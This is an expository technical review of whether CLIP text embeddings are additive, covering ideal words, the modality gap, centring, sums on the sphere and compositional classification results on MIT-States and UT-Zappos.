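# Linear structure and concept decomposition in CLIP text embeddings

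## CLIP text embeddings and what it means to call them linear

CLIP is a pair of neural networks, one for text and one for images, that OpenAI released in 2021. Each network turns its input into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and OpenAI trained the two together so that a photograph of a dog and the caption "a photo of a dog" get similar vectors. The vector for a whole text is its text embedding. People use these embeddings to classify images, search picture collections and guide image generators.

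Many experiments suggest that the embedding of a phrase such as "a red car" is roughly the sum of one vector for the colour and another for the object. If so, one could find or remove a concept in an embedding with little more than addition and subtraction. But researchers mean several different things when they call the embeddings linear, and evidence for one may not support another.

### How a text becomes a vector

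*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes how the model encodes text. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, and adds a marker at the end. Each token becomes a vector, called a token state, and a transformer updates these states through a stack of layers that mix information between positions. A mask ensures that each state depends only on its own token and earlier ones. In "a red car", the state at "red" therefore contains nothing about the car. Only the state at the end-of-text marker depends on the entire text, and CLIP uses that state as its summary of the text.

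The encoder normalises this final state, multiplies it by a learned matrix $W$ that maps it into the space shared with images, and divides the result by its length. Writing $h_{\text{end}}$ for the normalised state of a text $x$, the text embedding is

$$u(x) = \frac{W h_{\text{end}}(x)}{\lVert W h_{\text{end}}(x)\rVert}.$$

The other token states play no further part in CLIP itself, although image generators such as Stable Diffusion take them as input.

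Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, is the standard measure of how alike they are. It equals their dot product because every embedding has length 1.

### Training and zero-shot classification

Training works on batches of $N$ matching image–caption pairs. Write $v_i$ for the embedding of the $i$-th image and $u_j$ for that of the $j$-th caption. One half of the objective, as Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, write it out, is

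$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i\cdot u_j/\tau)},$$

and the other half swaps the roles of image and text. The loss falls when an image is closer to its own caption than to the $N-1$ wrong ones. The temperature $\tau$ is itself a learned number, and in CLIP it ended up at 1/100. At that setting, an advantage of 0.05 in cosine similarity multiplies the odds in favour of a caption by $e^5$, or about 150, so quite small differences in angle settle which caption wins.

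The same arithmetic gives a classifier that needs no labelled images. This method, called zero-shot classification, embeds a caption for each class $c$ as $u_c$ and assigns an image with embedding $v$ to the class with the largest $v\cdot u_c$. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* interprets it as logistic regression in which the text encoder generates the weights.

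CLIP text embeddings are linear by construction in one sense, because each text vector acts as a linear function on image vectors. This doesn't constrain how text vectors relate to one another. A model could give "red car", "blue car" and "red house" three unrelated vectors and still sort photographs perfectly. If each text vector were the sum of a colour vector and an object vector, its score against an image would also be a sum. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) points out that this would reduce the number of comparisons. With ten colours and a hundred objects, one would compare an image with 110 vectors instead of 1,000.

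### From word analogies to a hypothesis

The hope that meanings might add up is older than CLIP. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace it to work from 2013 by Mikolov and colleagues, who found in a language model's word vectors that

$$\text{king} - \text{queen} \approx \text{man} - \text{woman}.$$

In this picture, adding a single gender vector to "king" gives a vector near "queen". The finding was less general than its fame suggests. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of the questions on one analogy test but under 30% on a larger one, BATS.

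In 2022 Elhage and colleagues gave the broader idea its current form, the linear representation hypothesis, according to which neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. This is not true of all features. Language models represent the days of the week as a circle, for instance, and no single direction captures a circle. The weaker claim that some features are directions is very hard to refute, and Lee and colleagues doubt that it deserves to be called a hypothesis. They want any such claim to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset.

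That evidence comes from word vectors and language models. For CLIP's text embeddings, a plot of six points gives only a hint of similar structure. Trager and colleagues embedded strings built on "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" and plotted them in three dimensions. The edges of the resulting figure were roughly parallel, even though the words share no substring that could explain it.

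### Additivity, readout and sparse combination

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. Three of these claims matter for CLIP.

*Additivity* is a claim about a grid of phrases, say every combination of certain colours with certain objects. The embeddings are additive if there are vectors $u_0$, $a$ and $b$ such that, for every pair,

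$$u(\text{colour}, \text{object}) = u_0 + a_{\text{colour}} + b_{\text{object}}.$$

Trager and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when changing one value shifts the embedding by the same vector, whatever the other values are. For example, the step from "red car" to "blue car" must equal the step from "red house" to "blue house". This is the relation in the king–queen analogy, applied to every combination of colours and objects. They call the best-fitting component for a single value, such as "red", an ideal word. The condition is strong. Five colours and four objects make twenty phrases, whose vectors could span twenty dimensions if they were arbitrary but span at most eight if they are additive.

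*Linear readout* of a single concept means that there is a direction $w$ such that $w\cdot u$ is high for texts that involve the concept and low for the rest. The usual test is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on frozen embeddings.

*Sparse combination* is the claim that every text embedding is close to a sum $\sum_k c_k d_k$, where the concept vectors $d_1,\dots,d_K$ come from one fixed dictionary and only a few coefficients $c_k$ are nonzero. The dictionary often has more vectors than the space has dimensions. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) treats this as a different formulation of the hypothesis from the one about analogies. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, list conditions that would make it true of CLIP: texts and images involve few concepts each, the encoders ignore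 everything except those concepts, the encoders are linear in them, and the two encoders agree. Linearity is therefore one of their assumptions, and they say they don't expect the conditions to hold exactly.

It's tempting to think that these stand or fall together. They don't, and small made-up cases are enough to show it.

A linear probe can succeed on vectors that have no additive structure. If we give our twenty phrases random vectors in 512 dimensions, there are so few points in so large a space that a hyperplane can separate them in any way we like. A probe fitted to these vectors will therefore identify "red" in them without error. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) shows more generally that, with enough features, even a random non-linear map allows linear readout of almost any smooth target. It proposes requiring more than a good probe score, including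 success outside the training distribution. Linear readout doesn't imply sparse combination either. If one coordinate records whether a text mentions red and the other 511 vary without any pattern, we can read off red but can't rebuild the vector from a short sum.

Conversely, embeddings can be additive even when no readout can recover the concepts in them. If we ignore that CLIP's vectors have length 1, the parts for red and blue could be 0 and 1 along some direction, and the parts for car and house could be 0 and 1 along the same direction. Additivity would be exact, but "blue car" and "red house" would fall on the same point, so no readout could recover their colours.

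Additivity yields a short sum within one grid, but not a dictionary for everything, because the part for "green" that we get from cars and houses may differ from the part we get from apples and politicians. A dictionary can also work where additivity fails. For instance, it can have a separate entry for glasshouses that contributes to "green house" and to no other green thing.

When a dictionary has more entries than the space has dimensions, the entries overlap, so a dot product between a sparse combination of entries and any one entry picks up traces of others. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) therefore treats "represented linearly" and "accessible linearly" as separate properties.

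Even when a concept has both a readout direction and a characteristic step, the two may not be the same vector. Yao and colleagues explain that if we stretch the space along some axis, a step along that axis gets longer, while a probe must shrink there to give the same scores as before. The two are easy to confuse because both are lists of 512 numbers, but a direction that detects a concept well may work poorly when added to or subtracted from an embedding.

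### Why the text encoder need not behave this way

Two features of CLIP seem to count against additivity. First, its text encoder is a transformer, so every earlier token can affect the final state, and the difference between "green house" and "house" need not match the difference between "green car" and "car". Older word vectors gave "green" the same vector in every context, which made adding vectors a natural thing to try. Second, CLIP's training objective contains no term that rewards sums.

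The other is the scaling to length 1, which puts all embeddings on a sphere. Sums of points on a sphere generally leave the sphere. Exact additivity is still possible there, but only in a special arrangement: "red car", "blue car", "red house" and "blue house" would form a parallelogram with all four corners on the sphere, and such a parallelogram has to be a rectangle. The step between colours would be exactly perpendicular to the step between objects. (In that ideal case the colours could not collide as they did above, and readout would follow from additivity. Real embeddings are at best approximately additive, so the inference isn't available.)

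Trager and colleagues nonetheless argue that we should expect approximate sums, because the training objective contains an exponential. CLIP in effect defines a joint probability for a text $x$ and an image $y$, with $\log p(x,y) = u_x\cdot v_y + c$. Since the logarithm turns products into sums, the text embeddings of a grid are additive exactly when the probability splits into a product of one factor for each component. This means colour and object must be independent given the image, so that learning the object is a car doesn't change how likely each colour is for that image. This is plausible for ordinary colours and objects, but much less so for "green house".

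The argument relies on strict independence, which the paper recognises is a strong assumption. The paper also offers a weaker condition, that the ranking of colours for an image never depends on which object the caption names. But this condition forces additivity only if it holds for image vectors spread over the entire sphere, and real image vectors are much less spread out. We therefore have good reason to look for additivity in CLIP's text embeddings, but we have to measure how much there is.

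### The modality gap and centring

Liang and colleagues embedded 5,000 images and their captions from MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. The image and caption embeddings occupied completely separate regions of a sphere of radius 1, a separation called the modality gap. Their centres were 0.82 apart.

Each set also bunches together. At the final layer of CLIP's text transformer, the average cosine similarity between two captions was 0.51, whereas two random directions in 512 dimensions have a cosine near zero. The captions therefore lie in a narrow cone. If unit vectors have an average pairwise cosine of 0.51, their mean has a length of about 0.71, and this shared component accounts for about half of the squared length of a typical vector.

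Researchers still disagree about why the gap exists. Liang and colleagues found that untrained networks already map their inputs into a narrow cone, and that each random initialization produces a different cone. The two encoders' embeddings therefore start apart, and contrastive training preserves the separation. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports a simulation without those initial causes in which the gap was still present after training, and attributes the gap to the contrastive objective. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including mismatched pairs, the temperature and insufficient training.

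For questions about linearity, the shape of the gap between image and text embeddings matters more than its cause, and it is fairly simple. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, studied CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model from Google, across 23 combinations of encoder and dataset. A single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the image mean and the text mean. To a first approximation, then, the gap is a constant offset, and Trager and colleagues suggest treating modality as another additive factor, like colour. But Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, found that the difference in means explains most, but not all, of the mismatch between image and text embeddings. They trace the rest to concept vectors that are active for only one of the two. On the other hand,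 Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, found many concept directions nearly perpendicular to the directions that separate text from images.

Most analyses deal with this by first centring the embeddings, which means subtracting their mean. Centring doesn't change the differences between embeddings, so it neither creates nor destroys additivity. It does change cosine similarities a great deal, because it removes the large shared component that raised them. Trager and colleagues don't trust the original zero point because it doesn't correspond to an empty text or to anything else in particular. Bhalla and colleagues centred because they wanted to rebuild image embeddings from word embeddings using only positive weights, and positive sums of vectors from the text cone can't reach the image cone. They subtracted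 the image mean from the image embeddings and the text mean from the word embeddings, and rescaled everything to length 1.

Cosines between centred embeddings depend on which mean is subtracted, and the mean of MSCOCO captions differs from the mean of a grid of colour phrases. Rescaling after centring is non-linear, so vectors that were exactly additive before it will generally not be additive afterwards. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) reviews evidence that CLIP's embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Centring does not remove this unevenness, so those directions still dominate the cosines.

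Centring also affects how the model compares images with texts. In Sharma and Saxena's experiments, subtracting each modality's full mean raised zero-shot accuracy by 2.47 percentage points on average, while deleting the main gap direction and rescaling lowered it by 9.14, although people describe both operations as removing the gap. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) found that the effect of centring on CLIP's accuracy ranged from a loss of 4.2 points on a set of flower photographs to a gain of 4.1 on satellite images, and recommends centring as a diagnostic rather than as an improvement.

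## Splitting a phrase's embedding into a sum of parts

Suppose we have the embeddings of every combination of some colours and some objects, and we want a separate vector for each colour and each object. Trager and colleagues showed that we can compute these vectors by averaging. The vector for "red" is the average embedding of all the red phrases minus the average of all the embeddings. This takes no training. Adding a colour vector and an object vector to the overall average then approximates the phrase's embedding, and no other choice of vectors gives a smaller total squared error across all the phrases.

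### Making the parts unique

The definition allows any number of factors. If a phrase $z$ combines the values $z_1,\dots,z_k$, say a size, a colour and an object, the embeddings are additive when

$$u_z = u_{z_1}+\dots+u_{z_k}$$

for every combination. The published version of the paper by Trager and colleagues calls such embeddings "linearly factored", and another version calls them "decomposable".

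This equation doesn't determine the parts uniquely. We can add any vector to all the colour parts and subtract it from all the object parts without changing any of the sums. The vector for "red" could therefore point in any direction, so we can't learn anything about red from that vector alone.

The remedy is to move whatever the phrases share into a constant $u_0$ and require the parts of each factor to sum to zero:

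$$u_z = u_0+u_{z_1}+\dots+u_{z_k},\qquad \sum_{z_i} u_{z_i}=0\ \text{ for each factor } i.$$

If the embeddings are additive, only one set of vectors satisfies these conditions. Averaging the equation over all phrases cancels every part and leaves only $u_0$, so $u_0$ must be the mean embedding. Averaging over just the red phrases cancels the object parts and leaves $u_0+u_{\text{red}}$. These centred parts are called ideal words.

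An ideal word depends on which alternatives are in the grid. If the grid's only colours are red and blue, the ideal word for blue is the negative of the ideal word for red. Adding green phrases changes both vectors but not the difference between them.

### Averaging when the embeddings are not additive

Real embeddings are at best approximately additive, so Trager and colleagues look for the additive vectors $\tilde u_z$ that minimise $\sum_z\lVert u_z-\tilde u_z\rVert^2$. The same averages solve this problem. At the minimum, the errors must sum to zero over each row and column of the grid, such as the red phrases or the car phrases, and subtracting the averages ensures this. This is a two-way analysis of variance without the interaction term. The averages also stay optimal if we measure length with a different inner product, because stretching the space along some axis stretches the ideal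 words in the same way.

A small example with invented two-dimensional vectors, which we don't scale to length 1, shows the procedure.

| Phrase | Embedding | Sum of parts | Interaction residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| red car | (3, 1) | (3, 0.75) | (0, 0.25) |
| red house | (1, 3) | (1, 3.25) | (0, −0.25) |
| blue car | (3, −1) | (3, −0.75) | (0, −0.25) |
| blue house | (1, 2) | (1, 1.75) | (0, 0.25) |

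The mean of the four embeddings is (2, 1.25). The red phrases average (2, 2), so the ideal word for red is (0, 0.75), and the one for blue is (0, −0.75). The car phrases average (3, 0), so the ideal word for car is (1, −1.25), and the one for house is (−1, 1.25). The sum of the mean and the ideal words for red and car is (3, 0.75), which is 0.25 away from the true embedding of "red car".

Every phrase has an interaction residual of that size because the step from blue to red is (0, 2) for cars but only (0, 1) for houses. The ideal words give a step of (0, 1.5) for both. If "blue house" were at (1, 1), the two steps would be equal and the residuals would be zero.

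In a larger grid, one odd phrase can have a much larger residual than the rest, but it also shifts the ideal words. If the embeddings for five colours and four objects are exactly additive, except that "green house" is displaced from its additive position, the residual for "green house" contains only 60% of that displacement. The other 40% goes into the mean and the ideal words, including 20% into the ideal word for green.

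Trager and colleagues therefore use weighted averages instead of plain ones. Each value of a factor gets a positive weight, and the weight of a phrase is the product of the weights of its values. Giving "house" a low weight reduces the effect of "green house", which can be read as "greenhouse", on the ideal word for green.

### Ideal words and actual words

The ideal word for red is a different vector from the embedding of the text "red". CLIP scales the text embedding to length 1, but the ideal word can have any length and lacks the large component that all text embeddings share. More importantly, CLIP encodes "red" on its own as a complete caption, whereas the ideal word represents how "red" changes the embedding when combined with the other words in the grid, so it can differ from one grid to the next.

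The length of an ideal word can be informative. In one plot, Trager and colleagues combined the openings "a photo of a" and "a picture of a" with the words "place", "object" and "person". The ideal words for the openings were short, as expected, since "photo" and "picture" mean nearly the same thing. They were not short when the text encoder was untrained.

Trager and colleagues never rescale ideal words or their sums to length 1, even though CLIP does this to all its embeddings. Their reason is that the length of a text vector has no fixed meaning in the model's probabilities, because we could transform all text vectors by any invertible matrix and compensate in the image vectors without changing any score.

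Trager and colleagues also tried to approximate phrase embeddings by averaging the embeddings of the actual attribute and object words, using labels from UT-Zappos, a collection of shoe photographs. The mean squared distance between these averages and the phrase embeddings was 0.51, compared with 0.16 for sums of ideal words. Ideal words were guaranteed to do at least as well, because the averages of actual words are themselves an additive set and ideal words give the closest such set. But actual words were almost useless as parts here, since their error was close to the average squared distance between two phrase embeddings, which was 0.58.

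### Independence given the image

The argument for expecting additivity relies on its equivalence to independence given the image, which can be proved in a few lines. If we absorb the temperature into the vectors, $\log p(x,y)=u_x\cdot v_y+c$ for a text $x$ and an image $y$.

Suppose the embeddings are additive, with $a$ for the colour part and $b$ for the object part. Among the phrases of the grid,

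$$p(\text{colour},\text{object}\mid y)\ \propto\ \exp(a_{\text{colour}}\cdot v_y)\,\exp(b_{\text{object}}\cdot v_y).$$

One factor involves only the colour and the other only the object, so the two are independent given the image.

Now suppose instead that colour and object are independent given every image. Then the odds of red against blue must be the same for cars as for houses. Taking logarithms,

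$$(u_{\text{red car}}-u_{\text{blue car}})\cdot v_y=(u_{\text{red house}}-u_{\text{blue house}})\cdot v_y .$$

The vector $\Delta=u_{\text{red car}}-u_{\text{blue car}}-u_{\text{red house}}+u_{\text{blue house}}$ thus has a dot product of zero with every image embedding. If the image embeddings span the space, $\Delta$ must be zero, so the step from blue to red is the same for cars and houses. Repeating the argument for every pair of colours and every pair of objects shows that the embeddings are additive. The spanning condition is mild, since even vectors in a narrow cone can span the whole space. In the example above, $\Delta$ is (0, 1), four times the residual of "red car".

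The equivalence is exact, but text embeddings can be very close to additive while the model's probabilities are far from independent. With the temperature $\tau$ restored, the odds of red against blue differ between cars and houses by a factor of $e^{\Delta\cdot v_y/\tau}$. At CLIP's temperature of 1/100, even $\Delta\cdot v_y=0.02$ gives a factor of $e^2$, or about 7. Small residuals therefore don't confirm that the near-additivity comes from independence.

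Independence only has to hold for the uncertainty that remains once we have seen the image. Cars may be red more often than houses are, but a clear photograph settles both the colour and the object, so neither tells us anything more about the other. Independence fails when the image leaves both uncertain and they are correlated in the world. If a blurry fruit could be a tomato or a lime, for example, learning that it's a lime also tells us that it's green.

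UT-Zappos is a real case of this kind. Its labels combine 16 materials with 12 types of shoe, and *Compositionality with Primitives* (Vaish, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) describes the two as strongly coupled, with many materials appearing in only a few types. When a photograph doesn't reveal the material, the type of shoe is a good clue. So if CLIP learned this regularity in training, we should expect its probabilities to depart from independence.

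This argument can't explain all of the additivity. Trager and colleagues repeated their plots using a text encoder with random weights. When the strings in a grid shared words, as "red car" and "red house" do, their embeddings were still roughly additive. The encoder had not been trained on any images, so this part of the structure must come from the repeated wording. In grids without shared words, such as king and queen or countries and their capitals, the structure appeared only after training.

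### When the ranking is enough

Classification requires only that the right label be the most probable, so it doesn't need independence. Trager and colleagues define a *mode* condition, which holds for an image if its most probable colour is the same whichever object the caption names, and likewise for every other factor. The *order* condition requires the whole ranking of colours to stay the same. Independence implies the order condition, which implies the mode condition. When each factor has only two values, the mode and order conditions are equivalent.

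If the mode condition holds for an image, ideal words give it the same label as the full captions do, even if the embeddings are not close to additive. Suppose red scores highest among the car captions, among the house captions, and so on for every object. Then red also scores highest when we average over the objects. Ideal words are built from these averages, so they select red too.

Suppose the order condition holds for every image vector on the sphere. Then the step from "blue car" to "red car" and the step from "blue house" to "red house" have positive dot products with exactly the same image vectors, so they point in the same direction. The same argument applies to the steps from "blue car" to "blue house" and from "red car" to "red house". Unless all four embeddings lie on one line, they therefore form a parallelogram, so the matching steps also have equal lengths and the embeddings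 are additive.

Our four phrases violate both conditions. An image vector of (6, 5) gives scores of 23 for "red car", 21 for "red house", 13 for "blue car" and 16 for "blue house". Car scores higher than house in the red captions but lower in the blue ones. The full caption with the highest score is "red car". The ideal words score −0.25 for car and 0.25 for house, so using them gives "red house" instead. A small residual can change the label when two captions have nearly equal scores.

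### Classifying images with ideal words

Trager and colleagues tested whether ideal words could replace full captions in zero-shot classification, using ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP. They decomposed only the text embeddings, not the image embeddings. The MIT-States dataset contains photographs with labels such as "rusty bucket" and "mossy roots". Its 115 adjectives and 245 nouns make 28,175 pairs, and it has 12,995 test images. The UT-Zappos dataset has 192 pairs and 2,914 test images. Most pairs never occur in the test images, but the classifiers had to consider every pair.

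The "full captions" method compared each image with captions such as "an image of a rusty bucket". The "actual words" method used separate captions for the attribute and the object, such as "image of a rusty object" and "image of a bucket". The "ideal words" method averaged the embeddings of the full captions to get one vector for each attribute and one for each object. The table gives the percentages of images for which each method identified the right pair, the right attribute and the right object.

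| Dataset | Method | Pair | Attribute | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | full captions | 7.7 | 16.2 | 47.8 |
| MIT-States | actual words | 10.0 | 19.3 | 49.3 |
| MIT-States | ideal words | 11.5 | 21.4 | 50.8 |
| UT-Zappos | full captions | 12.4 | 17.1 | 55.7 |
| UT-Zappos | actual words | 8.4 | 10.3 | 51.0 |
| UT-Zappos | ideal words | 10.8 | 19.2 | 55.3 |

On MIT-States, ideal words cut the comparisons per image from 28,175 to 360, but computing the averages still requires embedding every caption once.

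An accuracy of 11.5% is far above chance, since guessing among 28,175 pairs would succeed about 0.004% of the time. But we can't infer much about additivity from the absolute level, because it depends on how hard the photographs are, how many labels there are to choose from and how well CLIP recognises attributes. Vaish and colleagues tested the same version of CLIP with full captions, and it scored 8.0 on MIT-States and 91.7 on Clothing16K, a collection of photographs of clothes. (These scores are harmonic means of the accuracy on familiar and on unfamiliar pairs.) This gap is poor evidence that text embeddings are more additive when they describe clothes.

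The comparison between methods is more informative, because if the text embeddings were exactly additive, full captions and ideal words would produce the same label for any given image. On MIT-States, ideal words are 3.8 points more accurate than full captions, so leaving out the interaction residuals changed the label for at least 3.8% of the images. Averaging may improve accuracy by smoothing out quirks in the embeddings of rarely written pairs, though the experiment doesn't establish this. Equal accuracies wouldn't have proved additivity, because the mode condition alone would also produce them, as would errors that happened to cancel.

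On UT-Zappos, ideal words beat full captions on materials and nearly matched them on shoe types, yet got fewer pairs right. If getting the material right were independent of getting the type right, the accuracies in the table would imply 9.5% of pairs correct for full captions and 10.6% for ideal words. Ideal words came close to their expected accuracy, while full captions exceeded theirs by about three points. This would happen if the residuals contained information about which materials go with which shoes. However, the difference in pair accuracy is only about 47 images, and Trager and colleagues give no error bars for it.

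Vaish and colleagues later found a similar pattern with actual words. Using separate captions for attributes and objects raised CLIP's score on MIT-States from 8.0 to 10.6 but lowered it on UT-Zappos from 11.8 to 9.6.

### Adding an image difference to a text

Trager and colleagues combined text and image vectors in a retrieval experiment. They used five example photographs of a garment and a description such as "a person wearing [this shirt] sitting on a couch" to search for a matching photograph of that garment. The experiment used 50 garments and 221 test images from DeepFashion2, a collection of fashion photographs.

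They embedded the sentence with the ordinary word "shirt", subtracted the mean image embedding of all shirts and added the mean image embedding of the five examples. This assumes that the step from a generic shirt to this particular one is the same in every setting (additivity) and is similar in text and image embeddings.

The measure was mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the right photograph always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. The method scored 37.0. PALAVRA, which trains a new token for each garment, scored 28.4, a figure Trager and colleagues took from its original paper. The sentence alone, with the word "shirt", scored 17.6.

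Most of the gain depended on subtracting the mean embedding of all shirts. Adding the examples' mean without this subtraction lowered the score to 22.1. The mean embedding of five photographs includes what photographs of shirts have in common, and the subtraction leaves what distinguishes this shirt. The result supports the idea that differences between image embeddings carry over to text embeddings. No text names that particular shirt, so we can't use the result to judge how closely the sum matches a real text embedding.

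### The "green house" images

Given the prompt "a photo of a green house", Stable Diffusion 2.1 generates images influenced by the meaning of "greenhouse", because the word "house" changes how the text encoder represents "green". Trager and colleagues computed ideal words from five colours and four objects. When they gave the generator $u_0+u_{\text{green}}+u_{\text{house}}$ instead, it produced green-coloured houses, because averaging over all the objects had largely removed the greenhouse meaning.

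They could also restore the greenhouse meaning by giving "house" all the weight when computing the ideal word for "green". Amplifying the resulting vector made the pictures look more like greenhouses, whereas amplifying the vector computed with equal weights made them greener.

Ideal words even transferred between grids to some extent. Colours from one set of phrases worked with objects from an entirely different set, although keeping the objects centred in the picture required doubling their ideal words. Adding a place as a third factor worked for "on the beach" and "on a street" but failed for "underwater" and "in a volcano".

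These images illustrate the method well, but they are weaker evidence about text embeddings than they seem. Stable Diffusion takes token states as input, so the authors concatenated each prompt's token states from before the final projection into one long vector and averaged those vectors. There are also only a handful of pictures, though the authors say they did not select them. In the most striking case, "green house", the phrase's embedding isn't close to the sum of its parts, and the sum is useful because it leaves out the phrase's idiomatic meaning.

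### Sums along the sphere

CLIP's embeddings lie on a sphere, but a sum of ideal words generally doesn't. *Parts of Speech-Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models* (2023) addressed this mismatch when finding subspaces for nouns, adjectives and other parts of speech. It did the linear algebra in the flat space that touches the sphere at the mean embedding, and mapped the results back to the sphere. In *Not Only Text*, Berasi, Farina and colleagues (2025) turned this into a way to split image embeddings into parts.

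Their starting point is the point $\mu$ on the sphere with the smallest average squared distance to the embeddings, where distance means the angle along the surface. They then replace each embedding $u$ by an arrow in the flat space touching the sphere at $\mu$. The arrow points along the shortest path from $\mu$ to $u$, and its length is the angle $\theta=\arccos(\mu\cdot u)$ between them:

$$\mathrm{Log}_\mu(u)=\theta\,\frac{u-(\mu\cdot u)\mu}{\lVert u-(\mu\cdot u)\mu\rVert}.$$

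Averaging the arrows for each attribute and each object gives the parts. To build a combination, they add its parts into one arrow $t$ and travel along the sphere in that direction for a distance $\lVert t\rVert$:

$$\mathrm{Exp}_\mu(t)=\cos\lVert t\rVert\,\mu+\sin\lVert t\rVert\,\frac{t}{\lVert t\rVert}.$$

A set of embeddings is *geodesically decomposable* if every member is such a combination. The parts are again unique if the parts for each factor sum to zero, and averaging gives the best approximation when errors are measured in the flat space. On a flat surface, the method reduces to that of Trager and colleagues. Exact flat sums would require the steps for colours and objects to be perpendicular, but this method does not, because every combination lands on the sphere.

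Anyone can write "a blue dog", but photographs of one are rare, so a grid of images will have some combinations missing. If we remove "blue house" from our four phrases to see the effect, blue averages (3, −1), the embedding of "blue car", while red still averages (2, 2). The step from blue to red changes from (0, 1.5) to (−1, 3), because it now includes part of the difference between cars and houses.

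Something similar happened with real photographs. In pictures generated from the sums, the part for "boat" added water even when it was combined with a desert. The sum of "tiger" and "horse" came out close to a zebra.

Photographs also contain backgrounds and other clutter, so Berasi and colleagues gave more weight to images that CLIP matched well with their own captions. This made little difference. On a version of the classification task with a restricted list of pairs, the supplement to *Not Only Text* (2025) reports harmonic means of 29.3 with the weights and 29.0 without them on UT-Zappos, and 23.4 and 22.9 on MIT-States. Full captions scored 15.3 on UT-Zappos and 26.3 on MIT-States, so sums of image parts did much better on the UT-Zappos shoe images and somewhat worse on MIT-States. The comparison is uneven because the sums used more than 20,000 labelled photographs for each dataset,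 while the captions used none.

Berasi and colleagues conclude that flat sums suffice for text embeddings but not for image embeddings. Curvature alone doesn't obviously explain this difference. On MIT-States the image embeddings were more spread out than the text embeddings, with average distances from their means of 0.78 and 0.67 radians, but on UT-Zappos the text embeddings were more spread out, at 0.56 against 0.49. Missing combinations and irrelevant detail in the images may matter as much as curvature. The case against flat sums is clearer for MERU, a model whose embeddings lie in hyperbolic space. Its image embeddings scored 16.0 on UT-Zappos with the curved method and 5.1 with flat sums.

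Vaish and colleagues tested whether the parts need to be summed before scoring an image. For flat text vectors it makes no difference, since an image's score against a sum equals the sum of its scores against the parts. On the sphere the two can differ. Scoring CLIP's image embeddings against the attribute and object parts separately, rather than against their sum, raised the harmonic mean on MIT-States from 9.4 to 10.9 but lowered it on UT-Zappos from 16.4 to 8.0.

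They attribute the low scores to the narrow spread of the shoe embeddings. After they whitened these embeddings, rescaling them to even out the variation across directions, separate scoring recovered to 13.8, and a variant that averages directly on the sphere rose from 9.3 to 22.8. But whitening also removes correlations between directions, so the experiment doesn't isolate spread as the cause. Separate scoring also never builds a combination, so its successes are better evidence for linear readout of attributes and objects than for additivity.

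So far every phrase or photograph has had one main object. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) extends the flat method to scenes with several objects. It finds that the embedding of a scene with two objects is close to a sum of two parts, one for each object. The match is closer for text than for images. The paper also finds that these object parts split further into parts for concepts such as colour and shape.

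## Measuring how nearly additive the embeddings are

Ideal words give the additive vectors closest to a grid of embeddings, but the fit may still be poor. To judge it, we need a score and the value that score would take for embeddings with no additive structure. Tests suggest that CLIP's text embeddings are much closer to additive than unrelated vectors would be, though well short of exactly additive. The most thorough measurements, however, come from image embeddings.

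### Joining two captions

Bhalla and colleagues tested how nearly additive the embeddings are in OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, an open reproduction of CLIP. They took two captions from MSCOCO, appended the second to the first, and embedded the two captions and the joined text as $z_a$, $z_b$ and $z_{ab}$. They then found the weights $w_a$ and $w_b$ that bring $w_a z_a + w_b z_b$ closest to $z_{ab}$. For images, they placed one picture in the top left quarter of a blank image and another in the bottom right quarter. The table gives the average weights and the cosine similarity between the weighted sum and the joint embedding.

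| Inputs | First weight | Second weight | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO captions | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet images | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR100 images | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| MIT-States images | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |

They conclude that a joint embedding is roughly the average of its two components, for text and images alike.

These numbers need a control, because CLIP's embeddings share a large common component. Two captions can therefore partly rebuild a third that has nothing to do with them. If every pair among three unit vectors has cosine $c$, the best weights and the resulting cosine are

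$$w_a=w_b=\frac{c}{1+c},\qquad \cos = c\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+c}}.$$

At $c=0.7$ the weights would be 0.41 and the cosine 0.76, close to the results for images, so the test would have shown nothing about the images.

The actual similarity between unrelated inputs seems to be lower. In an appendix, Bhalla and colleagues put the average cosine within each modality at around 0.3 on MSCOCO, while Liang and colleagues found 0.51 for captions. The table itself offers a check, because the length of a least-squares fit to a unit vector equals its cosine with that vector. Weights of 0.59 and 0.47 give a length of 0.88 only if the two captions have a cosine of about 0.37. (This treats the averages as if they described one typical pair.)

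| Cosine between unrelated captions | Weights expected by chance | Cosine expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.59 |

All of these values are far below the observed 0.88, so the joined caption resembles the sum of its parts. The same is true of the images, where the check implies cosines of 0.33 to 0.49 between them and so at most 0.57 by chance.

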